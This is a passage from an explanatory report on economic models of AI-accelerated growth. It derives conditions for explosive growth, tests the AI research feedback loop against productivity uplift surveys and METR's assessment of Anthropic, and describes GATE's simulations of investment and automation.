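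$$g_A = r_A f_A\,g_N, \qquad g_Q = r_Q f_Q\,g_N, \qquad g_Z = r_Z f_Z\,g_N.$$

Output depends on general productivity, ordinary capital and labour. If $\ell$ is labour's share of income, AI does a share $f_Y$ of labour's tasks, and capital grows as fast as output, then

$$g_Y = g_Z + (1-\ell)\,g_Y + \ell f_Y\,g_N,$$

which simplifies to

$$g_Y = \frac{g_Z}{\ell} + f_Y\,g_N.$$

Dividing by $\ell$ accounts for a loop that exists even without AI. When general productivity rises by 1%, the extra output pays for more buildings and machines, which raise output further. With labour's share at 60%, output eventually rises by 1.67% in total.

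Putting all of these growth rates into the equation for $g_N$ gives the condition for explosive growth:

$$f_Y + r_A f_A + r_Q f_Q + \frac{r_Z f_Z}{\ell} > 1.$$

### How much automation would be enough?

Davidson and colleagues put the returns to research at 1 for software and 5 for chips. For general research, Bloom and colleagues' value of 0.32 divided by a labour share of 0.6 gives 0.53. Automating output itself has a weight of 1. The share of tasks AI would have to do is one divided by the sum of the relevant weights:

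| Where AI does part of the work | Sum of weights | Automated share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output and all three kinds of research | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| Chip research alone | 5 | 20% |
| Software research alone | 1 | About 100% |
| General research alone | 0.53 | Impossible |

Automating all software research brings the sum to exactly one, which would produce steady exponential growth. Any automation in other sectors would then make growth explosive. In one of Davidson and colleagues' simulations, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. The sum is then 1.33, and the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

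The threshold for software alone depends heavily on the returns to software research. The evidence for language models allows values on both sides of one, and raising the value from 1 to 1.8 nearly halves the threshold:

| Returns to software research | Software alone | Software and chips | Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 17% | 13% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 16% | 13% |
| 1.4 | 71% | 16% | 13% |
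| 1.6 | 63% | 15% | 12% |
| 1.8 | 56% | 15% | 12% |

The other thresholds hardly change because they depend mostly on chips. So the dispute over whether the returns to software research are above one is crucial for an explosion from software alone, but matters much less if AI also does other work. Even if the returns were only 0.8, fully automating software research would be enough for an explosion if AI also did just over 3% of the work everywhere else.

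The returns to chip research matter more and are open to dispute. If the true value were 2 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 20% to 50% for chips alone and from 13% to 22% for automation everywhere. Past returns may also overstate future returns if chips are approaching physical limits. The condition determines whether growth eventually explodes, but not how long that takes. Chip research would speed up progress slowly at first, since companies have to design, manufacture and install new chips before anyone can use them.

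AI does far less of the economy's work than even low thresholds like 13% require, so these thresholds don't mean that an explosion is near. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for about 1.4% of their work in mid-2026. If AI did 1.4% of the work in output, chip research and general research, these would together contribute only 0.09 to the sum, and AI would still have to do 91% of software research for an explosion. Much of that 1.4% is also people using AI as an assistant rather than full automation.

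The thresholds also depend on the Cobb–Douglas form. If tasks are instead complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and there are a hundred AI workers per human, AI would have to do about 80% of tasks everywhere to have the same effect as doing 13% in the simple formula. Automation that spreads fast enough could still overcome this bottleneck.

### Data as a by-product of output

Production can also generate data as a by-product. For example, a self-driving taxi records every trip, and its maker can use the recordings to improve the driving software. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which this happens in every task. Machines get better at a task as data about it accumulate, and firms use a machine wherever it is cheaper than a person.

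In the model, a machine's productivity at a task is proportional to $D^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is between zero and one, so each extra piece of data helps less than the one before. Every unit of output adds to the data, and data never wear out. If the number of machines is fixed and they do nearly all the work, then

$$\dot{D} \propto D^{\eta}.$$

The exponent is below one, so this loop can't sustain acceleration. With $\eta$ at 0.5, ten times as much data makes machines about 3.2 times as productive. Data arrives 3.2 times as fast, but the stock is ten times as large, so its growth rate falls by about two-thirds. Automation slows down too. The share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time. For example, it might halve between year 10 and year 20, then take until year 40 to halve again.

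The result changes completely when output also pays for more machines. If people invest a constant share of output and machines don't wear out, the stock of machines grows in step with the stock of data. Once machines do almost everything, output is proportional to the number of machines multiplied by $D^{\eta}$, so

$$\dot{D} \propto D \times D^{\eta} = D^{1+\eta}.$$

The exponent is now above one however small $\eta$ is. If $\eta$ is only 0.1, each doubling of the data takes 93% as long as the last, and output reaches infinity in finite time. Farboodi and colleagues prove that this happens even when machines wear out quickly and tasks are strong complements, because machines become so productive that their output eventually far exceeds the cost of replacing them.

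Either kind of accumulation alone produces only limited growth, but the two together make growth explosive. Full automation already brings the economy to the threshold for explosive growth, as in Davidson and colleagues' condition when $f_Y$ is 1, and any further gain from data takes it past that threshold.

The proof makes strong assumptions about data, including that machines become more productive without limit as data accumulate. Farboodi and colleagues justify this by treating productivity as the inverse of a model's error. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes in reviewing contracts may be much more valuable, but once mistakes are rare, removing the rest may be worth little. If productivity levelled off at every task, data could no longer make growth accelerate.

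Data would also be harder to collect than in the model, where every producer shares them freely. Firms have reasons to keep their records private, and a lot of work leaves no useful record. For tasks that AI can't yet do at all, labs have to pay experts to create the data. Farboodi and colleagues think this may only be a problem at first, since AI could learn from its own work once it can do a task well enough for firms to use it.

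Even if the loop works, it may favour some industries for a long time. Farboodi and colleagues consider a group of tasks, such as those in software, where data from one task helps machines learn the others but is of little use in the rest of the economy. Stronger learning within the group can delay automation elsewhere, because it makes machines more valuable in software and draws them away from other work. The market may also put too few machines into tasks with little data, because a firm that automates such a task produces data that would help everyone but receives only its own share of the benefit.

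### Can the money keep coming?

All these loops depend on continued funding. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, while labs' revenue has grown by a factor of 3. At those rates, training spending would stay in proportion to revenue only if the price of compute fell by 25% to 40% a year.

Labs pay for most of their compute with money from outside investors, who expect much higher revenue later. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest that $Y$ could instead be interpreted as the budget a lab can raise. An impressive model might attract billions of dollars of investment before it earns anything, which would make the loop stronger than if labs relied on revenue alone. But nobody has a good estimate of how much better models lower the cost of raising money.

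Labs may also be able to earn more from the AI they already have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and found that the benefits to users were substantially larger than the companies' revenue. But competition may stop labs from charging much more.

Spending on AI compute can't outgrow the economy forever. If US spending kept growing at 144% a year, the rate Korinek and McKelvey estimate for 2023 to 2025, it would exceed current US GDP, roughly $30 trillion, in 2031. Cunningham and colleagues describe this limit as running out of GDP. Growth in compute would then have to slow to the economy's growth rate plus any gains from cheaper chips, unless AI had made the economy grow much faster.

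Whitfill and colleagues estimate what a slowdown in compute would do to AI agents. Less growth in compute means smaller increases in the size of training runs, and it also means fewer extra experiments and so slower algorithmic progress. In their model, the growth rate of METR's time horizon ($H$) is

$$g_H = \varepsilon_{H,T}\,(1+r)\,g_T,$$

if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so it would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

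They applied this to OpenAI's spending projection, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Agents would then manage month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

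The forecast assumes that experimental compute is the only input to research, which rules out a strong core loop. If AI researchers could find better algorithms without many more experiments, the delays would be shorter. The forecast also takes the path of spending as given. If slower progress disappointed customers and investors, labs might have less to spend than OpenAI projected, and the delays would be longer.

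Investment also has to turn into working data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite an *Economist* report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over the previous three years came to $85 billion.

The large cloud companies that build many of these data centres increasingly borrow to pay for them. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects these companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank estimates that the cloud companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, and it expects AI businesses to need still more financing in 2027.

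According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque," which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a lab that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales then rise even if customers aren't paying any more for AI, so those sales are weaker evidence that more capable AI is bringing in more revenue.

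Heavy borrowing can also slow the loop by raising interest rates. The Bank of England thinks demand for capital to build AI may be helping to push up real interest rates around the world. Higher rates would reduce how much compute a given amount of expected revenue can pay for.

If investors came to expect less revenue, the loop could run in reverse. Labs would raise less money and buy less compute, their models would improve more slowly, and investors would have another reason to invest less. Expectations can shift quickly. Morningstar reports that companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week in November, before prices partly recovered. Labs would keep the chips they had already bought, so the core loop could continue, but its strength would depend on how much AI researchers could achieve without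 more compute.

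## Testing the condition against current data

Public data give rough values for the returns to research and for the effect of algorithms on capabilities, but show very little about how much capabilities raise research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how large that last effect would have to be for AI progress to accelerate by itself, and compare it with what Anthropic's staff report about their own productivity. They test only the core loop, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the loops through the economy to work more slowly.

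### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

The core loop sustains acceleration if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

On the usual estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute also triple, so research effort does too, whatever weight each input has. The returns to research are then

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R} = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1.$$

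This leaves out the compute that labs use to run AI researchers. But the estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, before coding agents mattered, so it makes sense to compare it with research effort from the same period.

The capability slope, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is about 6.5 when $C$ is the exponential of the ECI. The condition becomes

$$\varepsilon_{R,C} > \frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15.$$

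Each extra ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift from Claude. Spreading that uplift evenly over the 16 points gives

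$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} = \frac{1.386}{16} \approx 0.087,$$

or about 9% per point. Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives the loop a strength of 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

The staff were describing another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the uplift doesn't correspond exactly to the 16 points. In their note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

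### Changing one number at a time

The paper works out only this central case. The table puts other plausible values into the same formula, one at a time. The last column multiplies the slope by $g_A + g_T$ to give the number of points the ECI would gain each year if training compute grew by a factor of 4.5.

| What changes | Threshold per ECI point | Estimate per ECI point | Strength of the loop | Implied yearly rise in the ECI |
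|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 9% | 0.56 | 17 |
| Algorithms improve 2.5 times a year | 18% | 9% | 0.47 | 16 |
| Algorithms improve 3.5 times a year | 13% | 9% | 0.64 | 18 |
| Algorithms improve 10 times a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 | 25 |
| Research effort grows 5 times a year | 23% | 9% | 0.38 | 17 |
| Uplift is 2 instead of 4 | 15% | 4% | 0.28 | 17 |
| The capability slope is 4.5 | 22% | 9% | 0.39 | 12 |

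The conclusion reverses only if algorithmic progress is tenfold, which is Anson Ho's best guess for the whole of training. One way to check that estimate is to compare the rise in the ECI it implies with the actual rise. The index gained 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 17 a year. The 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 took at most 17 months, since METR had tested Opus 4.8 by July 2026, so the index rose by at least 11 points a year over that period.

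If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, tenfold algorithmic progress would add 25 points a year to the ECI, which is faster than the data show. But Ho thinks that compute grew little in the year before February 2026. With no growth in compute, tenfold progress would add 15 points a year, which fits the data, while a tripling would add only 7. ECI data therefore don't rule out tenfold progress, the one case in which the loop is strong enough.

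Because $r$ is $g_A/g_R$, the threshold can also be written as

$$\varepsilon_{R,C} > \frac{g_R}{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,g_A}.$$

The denominator is the number of ECI points that better algorithms contribute each year. If research effort triples and each point raises it by 9%, the loop crosses the threshold when algorithms contribute more than about 12.7 points a year. That is three-quarters of the ECI's total rise if it gains 17 points a year, and more than the total if it gains 11.

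A lower slope would also help reconcile tenfold progress with the ECI. With a slope of 4.5 and growing compute, the index would rise by 17 points a year, but the threshold would be 11%, which the loop would again fail to reach. The answer therefore depends on how much compute labs have used for training since 2024, and there is little public data on that.

The ECI can't be used to check the cases in which research effort grows faster or the uplift is smaller, because neither changes the implied rise. Research effort could be growing fivefold a year. While the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference was growing 100-fold in six months, inference needed to make up only 5 or 6% of research spending for total research effort to grow at that rate. But a sudden jump in effort takes time to produce better algorithms, so dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that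 of research effort would then understate the returns to research.

### The share of spending on AI researchers

A lab's budget offers another way to estimate $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, without relying on what staff say. If labs minimise their costs, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ equals $S_K$, the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, times $\gamma$, which measures how many extra copies of a model a gain in quality is worth.

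Cunningham and colleagues put $\gamma$ at 0.15 to 0.3, using Epoch AI's 2023 report *Trading off compute in training and inference*, by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* summarises this work as showing that ten times more inference compute often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more training compute. A 1% rise in training compute is therefore equivalent to a 1 to 2% rise in inference compute. That 1% also raises $C$ by about 6.5%, so $6.5\gamma$ lies between 1 and 2, and $\gamma$ between 0.15 and 0.31.

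With $r$ at 1, the condition is

$$S_K > \frac{1}{6.5\,\gamma}.$$

Inference would have to take half of all research spending at the top of the range for $\gamma$, and all of it at the bottom, which would leave nothing for staff or experiments. An error in the slope of 6.5 wouldn't change this result, because Cunningham and colleagues also used the slope to calculate $\gamma$, so it cancels out. The result does depend on the returns to research. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the required share falls to between 24% and 48%.

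MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* provides a newer check, using models that reason at length before they answer. On a set of hard science questions, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of 111,300) to get the same score. If this ratio held for AI research, inference would need about 86% of the budget.

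Nobody outside the labs knows the actual share. OpenAI's share grew 100-fold, so it must have started at 1% or less, but it could have ended at almost any level. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on inference is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

If so, the budget suggests a weaker loop than the staff reports do. A gain of 9% per point would be right only if inference took between 29% and 58% of research spending. If it takes much less, staff may be overstating the uplift, or labs may be spending less on AI researchers than they should. Or $\gamma$ may be too low. The trade-off between training and inference has limits, and some problems may be too hard for a weak model however long it runs. A better model would then be worth far more than extra copies of the old one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their range combines two studies that used different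 tasks and generations of models.

### How much faster people work with AI

Randomised trials offer the cleanest evidence on uplift, because chance determines which tasks people do with AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 open-source developers. According to Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, AI slowed them down by about 20% on average, but they thought it had sped them up by about 20%. The trial supports the assumption that uplift was close to zero when Claude Code appeared.

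METR repeated the trial in late 2025 and found an overall speedup of 6% (discussed in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*). But METR (2026) considers this a poor estimate of the real effect. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others had trouble reporting their time because they did something else while an agent worked. The 6% figure is probably too low, since the unfinished tasks may be the ones where AI would have helped most. Such trials get harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

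Transcript data is easier to collect. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These estimates cover only work that staff chose to give to Claude Code, so they are weak evidence about the rest of a researcher's day.

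Surveys can cover the whole job. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know how much developers overestimated their speed in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR reviewed the public work of two respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain, and was confident that both had overstated it.

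The fourfold figure in the calibration comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

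Anthropic also has records that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a standard test where Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small model, the average speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. However, the test has a fixed goal and an automatic measure of success, which much research lacks.

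### From faster tasks to faster research

Writing code is only part of research, so an engineer who writes it eight times as fast does less than eight times as much research. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time writing code and that AI doesn't help with anything else. In a Cobb–Douglas function, eight times as much code multiplies their output by $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8.

This figure hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. It is 2.75 with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and 2.91 with an elasticity of 2. If code and other work are complements, researchers will move time away from coding as it gets faster. In that case, to have produced eight times as much code, they would have needed AI to speed up each hour of coding about 23 times, which would have freed a lot of time for other work.

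But AI-written code may take more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range would reduce the uplift to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

People also use AI for work they would never have done by hand. Suppose an agent helps a researcher build a chart viewer in an hour instead of a working week. The task went 40 times as fast, but if the viewer was worth only two hours of the researcher's time, the real gain was a factor of two. This is why METR asked about value as well as speed, and it probably explains much of the gap between the answers.

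Even a correct estimate of how much AI raises researchers' productivity overstates the effect on research, because research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Under this formula, a fourfold uplift in productivity multiplies research effort by only 2.1, and doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. If labour's exponent is a third, as Ho and Whitfill's spending figures suggest, a fourfold uplift multiplies research effort by 1.6.

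The table applies these weights to three estimates of uplift, again spread over 16 ECI points.

| Uplift for researchers | Labour is the only input | Labour has a weight of 55% | Labour has a weight of a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 8.7% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate) | 5.7% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 2 (top of METR's survey range) | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

All of these are below the central threshold of 15%. All but the first, which assumes that labs need no chips for experiments, are also below the 7% threshold for tenfold algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the gain for research tends to be smaller than that for human tasks, so their 9% is best read as a generous estimate of the average.

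### What an average can hide

The condition depends on how much the next point would add to research effort, and the last few points may have added far more than the average. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points raised research effort by a third and the last 8 tripled it. The total increase would still be fourfold and the average 9% per point. But the recent gain would be about 14% per point, just below the threshold, and the gain from the next few points could exceed it.

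Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise over time. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A model that can only finish lines of code saves a researcher a little typing, while one that can run an experiment overnight saves a day.

The evidence for a recent rise is mixed. According to Kwa, Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa's simplest model takes uplift to be the square root of this multiple, so uplift rose by 52% in the first quarter of 2026 but by only 17% in the second. In METR's survey, the median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027, which is a rise of 54% followed by an expected rise of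 25%. If capabilities keep improving at the same pace or faster, this forecast implies that each further point of capability will help respondents less than the last.

### Has progress already sped up?

If the loop is getting stronger, capabilities should be improving faster. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most direct test of this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They measured capabilities with Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

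METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica reports that the researchers are confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But the estimate of its size ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores, and drops to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80%.

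Anthropic's own statements have moved towards a similar figure. In April, its system card for Mythos Preview put the effect of AI "well short of" a doubling in the overall pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that by August the company was telling the public that AI sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

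A doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. A loop that is too weak for that still magnifies the effect of new staff and chips. If the loop has a strength of $s$, each 1% of growth in capabilities leads to another $s$%, which leads to another $s^2$%, and so on. With steady growth in staff and chips, the growth rate of capabilities eventually settles at

$$1 + s + s^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

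times what it would be without feedback. At the calibrated strength of 0.56, progress would settle at 2.3 times its old pace. METR's result is therefore about what Cunningham and colleagues' central case predicts. A loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubling on its way to faster growth, however, so the current pace alone can't distinguish the two.

### A sceptical reading

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model and concludes that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2. The values in the uplift table's column with a labour weight of a third would have to be 5 to 11 times higher to reach the 15% threshold, which is almost the same range. Naam still expects AI to improve very fast compared with other technologies, but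 argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that new ideas keep getting harder to find.

Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. A loop with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, Naam's range, would eventually make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR later said it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Even 1.3 is slightly too high for Naam's range, so METR's findings count against a loop that weak, but not against the conclusion that the loop falls short of the threshold. Naam and METR could still both be right if much of the speedup was a single burst as staff learned to use coding agents, or if it was confined to the well-defined tasks that benchmarks measure.

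Part of the disagreement comes from different data. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see steady progress apart from one jump with Mythos Preview. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but a doubling is equally compatible with a loop that never crosses the threshold.

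The follow-up *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated benchmark results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from the ECI overstate the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon do month-long research projects alone. It matters less for the strength of the loop, because the calibration doesn't assume that a given ECI score corresponds to a particular ability to do research, and the choice of scale doesn't affect the result.

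### Figures that labs could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list requests to AI companies and regard three unknowns as the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside labs, how labs divide research spending among people, data, experiments and inference, and how much models contribute to research, for example as a share of technical advances.

The training compute of models released since 2024 may be the most useful of these figures, because it would help show whether algorithms improve threefold or tenfold a year. That difference alone lowers the threshold from 15% to 7%. Measuring efficiency at several sizes of training run would show how far the slope for compute applies to algorithms. For research effort, the paper recommends that labs count researchers and engineers separately, split staff by seniority, and publish total R&D spending with a price index to adjust it.

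Inference spending would be easy to report and interpret. A lab that spent 5% of its research budget on AI researchers would be far below the required share, while one that spent 40% might be close to it if the returns to research were high.

The best way to measure $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ would be a randomised trial of extra capability. Existing trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, but the condition depends on how much a better model helps people who already have one. A lab could give some teams its newest model and others an older one. If the models were one point apart, the trial would struggle to distinguish a gain of 15% from one of 9%. If they were ten points apart, research effort would differ by a factor of 4.7 at the threshold and 2.4 at the estimated rate, a difference that even a small trial might detect. But this would measure only the average gain per point over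 the ten points, so the lab would have to repeat the trial with newer models to see whether the gain per point was rising.

Labs could also randomly vary how much staff and experimental compute teams get, to learn how well one replaces the other. Because this would be expensive, the paper suggests using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. METR also recommends asking managers rather than individual researchers, and asking about the value of the work rather than its speed.

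## What simulations of the whole system predict

The explosion condition shows whether growth explodes but not when, since a loop just above the threshold might take five years or fifty to change much. To get dates, a modeller has to choose starting values for chips, algorithms and output, specify how each one changes, and simulate the path. The simulation shows when growth speeds up, how far it goes and what happens on the way, but the results depend on every guess in the starting values.

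Later simulations followed the approach of Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. The report assumed that AI could do every cognitive task after a training run of about $10^{36}$ calculations, and that it would start taking over tasks with training runs several orders of magnitude smaller. The size of that gap largely determined how long the transition would last. Davidson thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years.

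### From money to automation

*GATE* borrowed this framework and added investment decisions. Its simulation starts in 2025 with world output of $110 trillion, 3.6 billion workers and $200 billion a year of spending on chips. An imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research, and divides the chips between training models and running them. The planner aims to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, with later years counting for less. The user sets everything else in advance, including population growth, the returns to research and the link between compute and automation.

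Better algorithms ($A$) improve every existing chip at once, while better chip designs help only with new purchases. Both follow the Jones equation, with money as the research input and an extra factor that slows progress near a technological limit. For algorithms, this gives

$$g_A \propto (\text{research spending})^{\lambda} \times A^{-\beta} \times \frac{\ln A_{\max} - \ln A}{\ln A_{\max} - \ln A_0},$$

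where $A_0$ is the starting level and $A_{\max}$ the highest possible one. The explanation of the default settings puts $\lambda$ at 0.14 and $\beta$ at 0.32, so the returns to software research ($r$) are only 0.44. For chips they are about 1.8. These values are low because they measure the return to money, and the model assumes that 1% more money buys only 0.35% more research labour. Raising software research spending a thousandfold, from $5 billion to $5 trillion a year, would at first make algorithms improve just 2.6 times as fast.

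In the simulation, AI therefore speeds up research mainly by making the world richer. The simulation tests the economic loops but largely leaves out the core loop. Epoch AI notes that algorithms could improve by several orders of magnitude within a year only if the economy grew by more than 1,000% a year.

Effective compute then determines the share of tasks that AI can do:

$$f = f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\frac{\log (X/X_{\text{start}})}{\log (X_{\text{full}}/X_{\text{start}})}.$$

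Here $X$ is the effective compute of the largest training run, $f_0$ is the share of tasks that machines can do at the start (10%), $X_{\text{start}}$ is the effective compute at which that share begins to rise, and $X_{\text{full}}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do every task. The default for $X_{\text{full}}$ is $10^{36.5}$, nearly 11 orders of magnitude above the largest run at the start of the simulation. $X_{\text{start}}$ is about six orders of magnitude lower than $X_{\text{full}}$, and between the two, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points to the automated share. Running a model for longer on a hard task can make up for a training run up to about 300 times too small.

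Chips not used for training run "digital workers". A digital worker needs $10^{15}$ calculations a year to do the easiest task and $10^{24}$ to do the hardest. At the model's starting prices, the hardware costs a tenth of a cent for the easiest task and $1 million for the hardest. Digital workers add to the human workers on each task AI can do. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, and they combine with ordinary capital to produce output.

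### The default path

Epoch AI reported in June 2025 that, with the default settings, the planner's best plan would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025 alone, about 24% of world output. Growth reaches 23% a year in 2027. It passes 20% when AI can do about 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them.

The planner spends so heavily because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all of their work, reaching that point even a year sooner would justify an enormous investment. According to the *GATE* launch announcement, the planner spends the money well before AI produces much of value, and takes it partly from ordinary investment. Even with modest returns to research, the simulated economy then has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

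Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the US actually spent $219 billion on AI compute in 2025, less than a hundredth of the planner's budget. Epoch AI considers the 23% growth figure extremely unlikely to come true, and isn't sure why investment is so much lower than in the model. It suggests that the world may be investing too little, but also that investors may have noticed something the model leaves out.

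The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of a hundredfold gap. The planner knows in advance that more compute will eventually automate every task and exactly how much compute that will take, which no investor knows. The planner also counts every benefit to society, whereas a lab's investors get only the part that the lab can charge for.

### What moves the result

The compute needed for full automation ranges from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, a factor of 12 to 15 a year, each order of magnitude takes about 11 months. Going from the bottom of the range to the top therefore delays full automation by about seven years, before allowing for any change in spending. The default value comes from an earlier estimate that compared AI with the human brain and with evolution, so the model's predicted dates depend on a loose biological analogy.

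Substitution between tasks affects how much growth a given amount of automation brings. With unlimited digital workers, the ceiling on effective labour is again $(1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$ times what people could do alone. The table gives that ceiling for the lowest, default and highest values of $\sigma$ in the model:

| Share of tasks AI can do | $\sigma = 0.17$ | $\sigma = 0.61$ | $\sigma = 0.83$ |
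|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 30% | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 8.5 times |
| 50% | 2.3 times | 5.8 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 16 times | 345 times | 1 million times |

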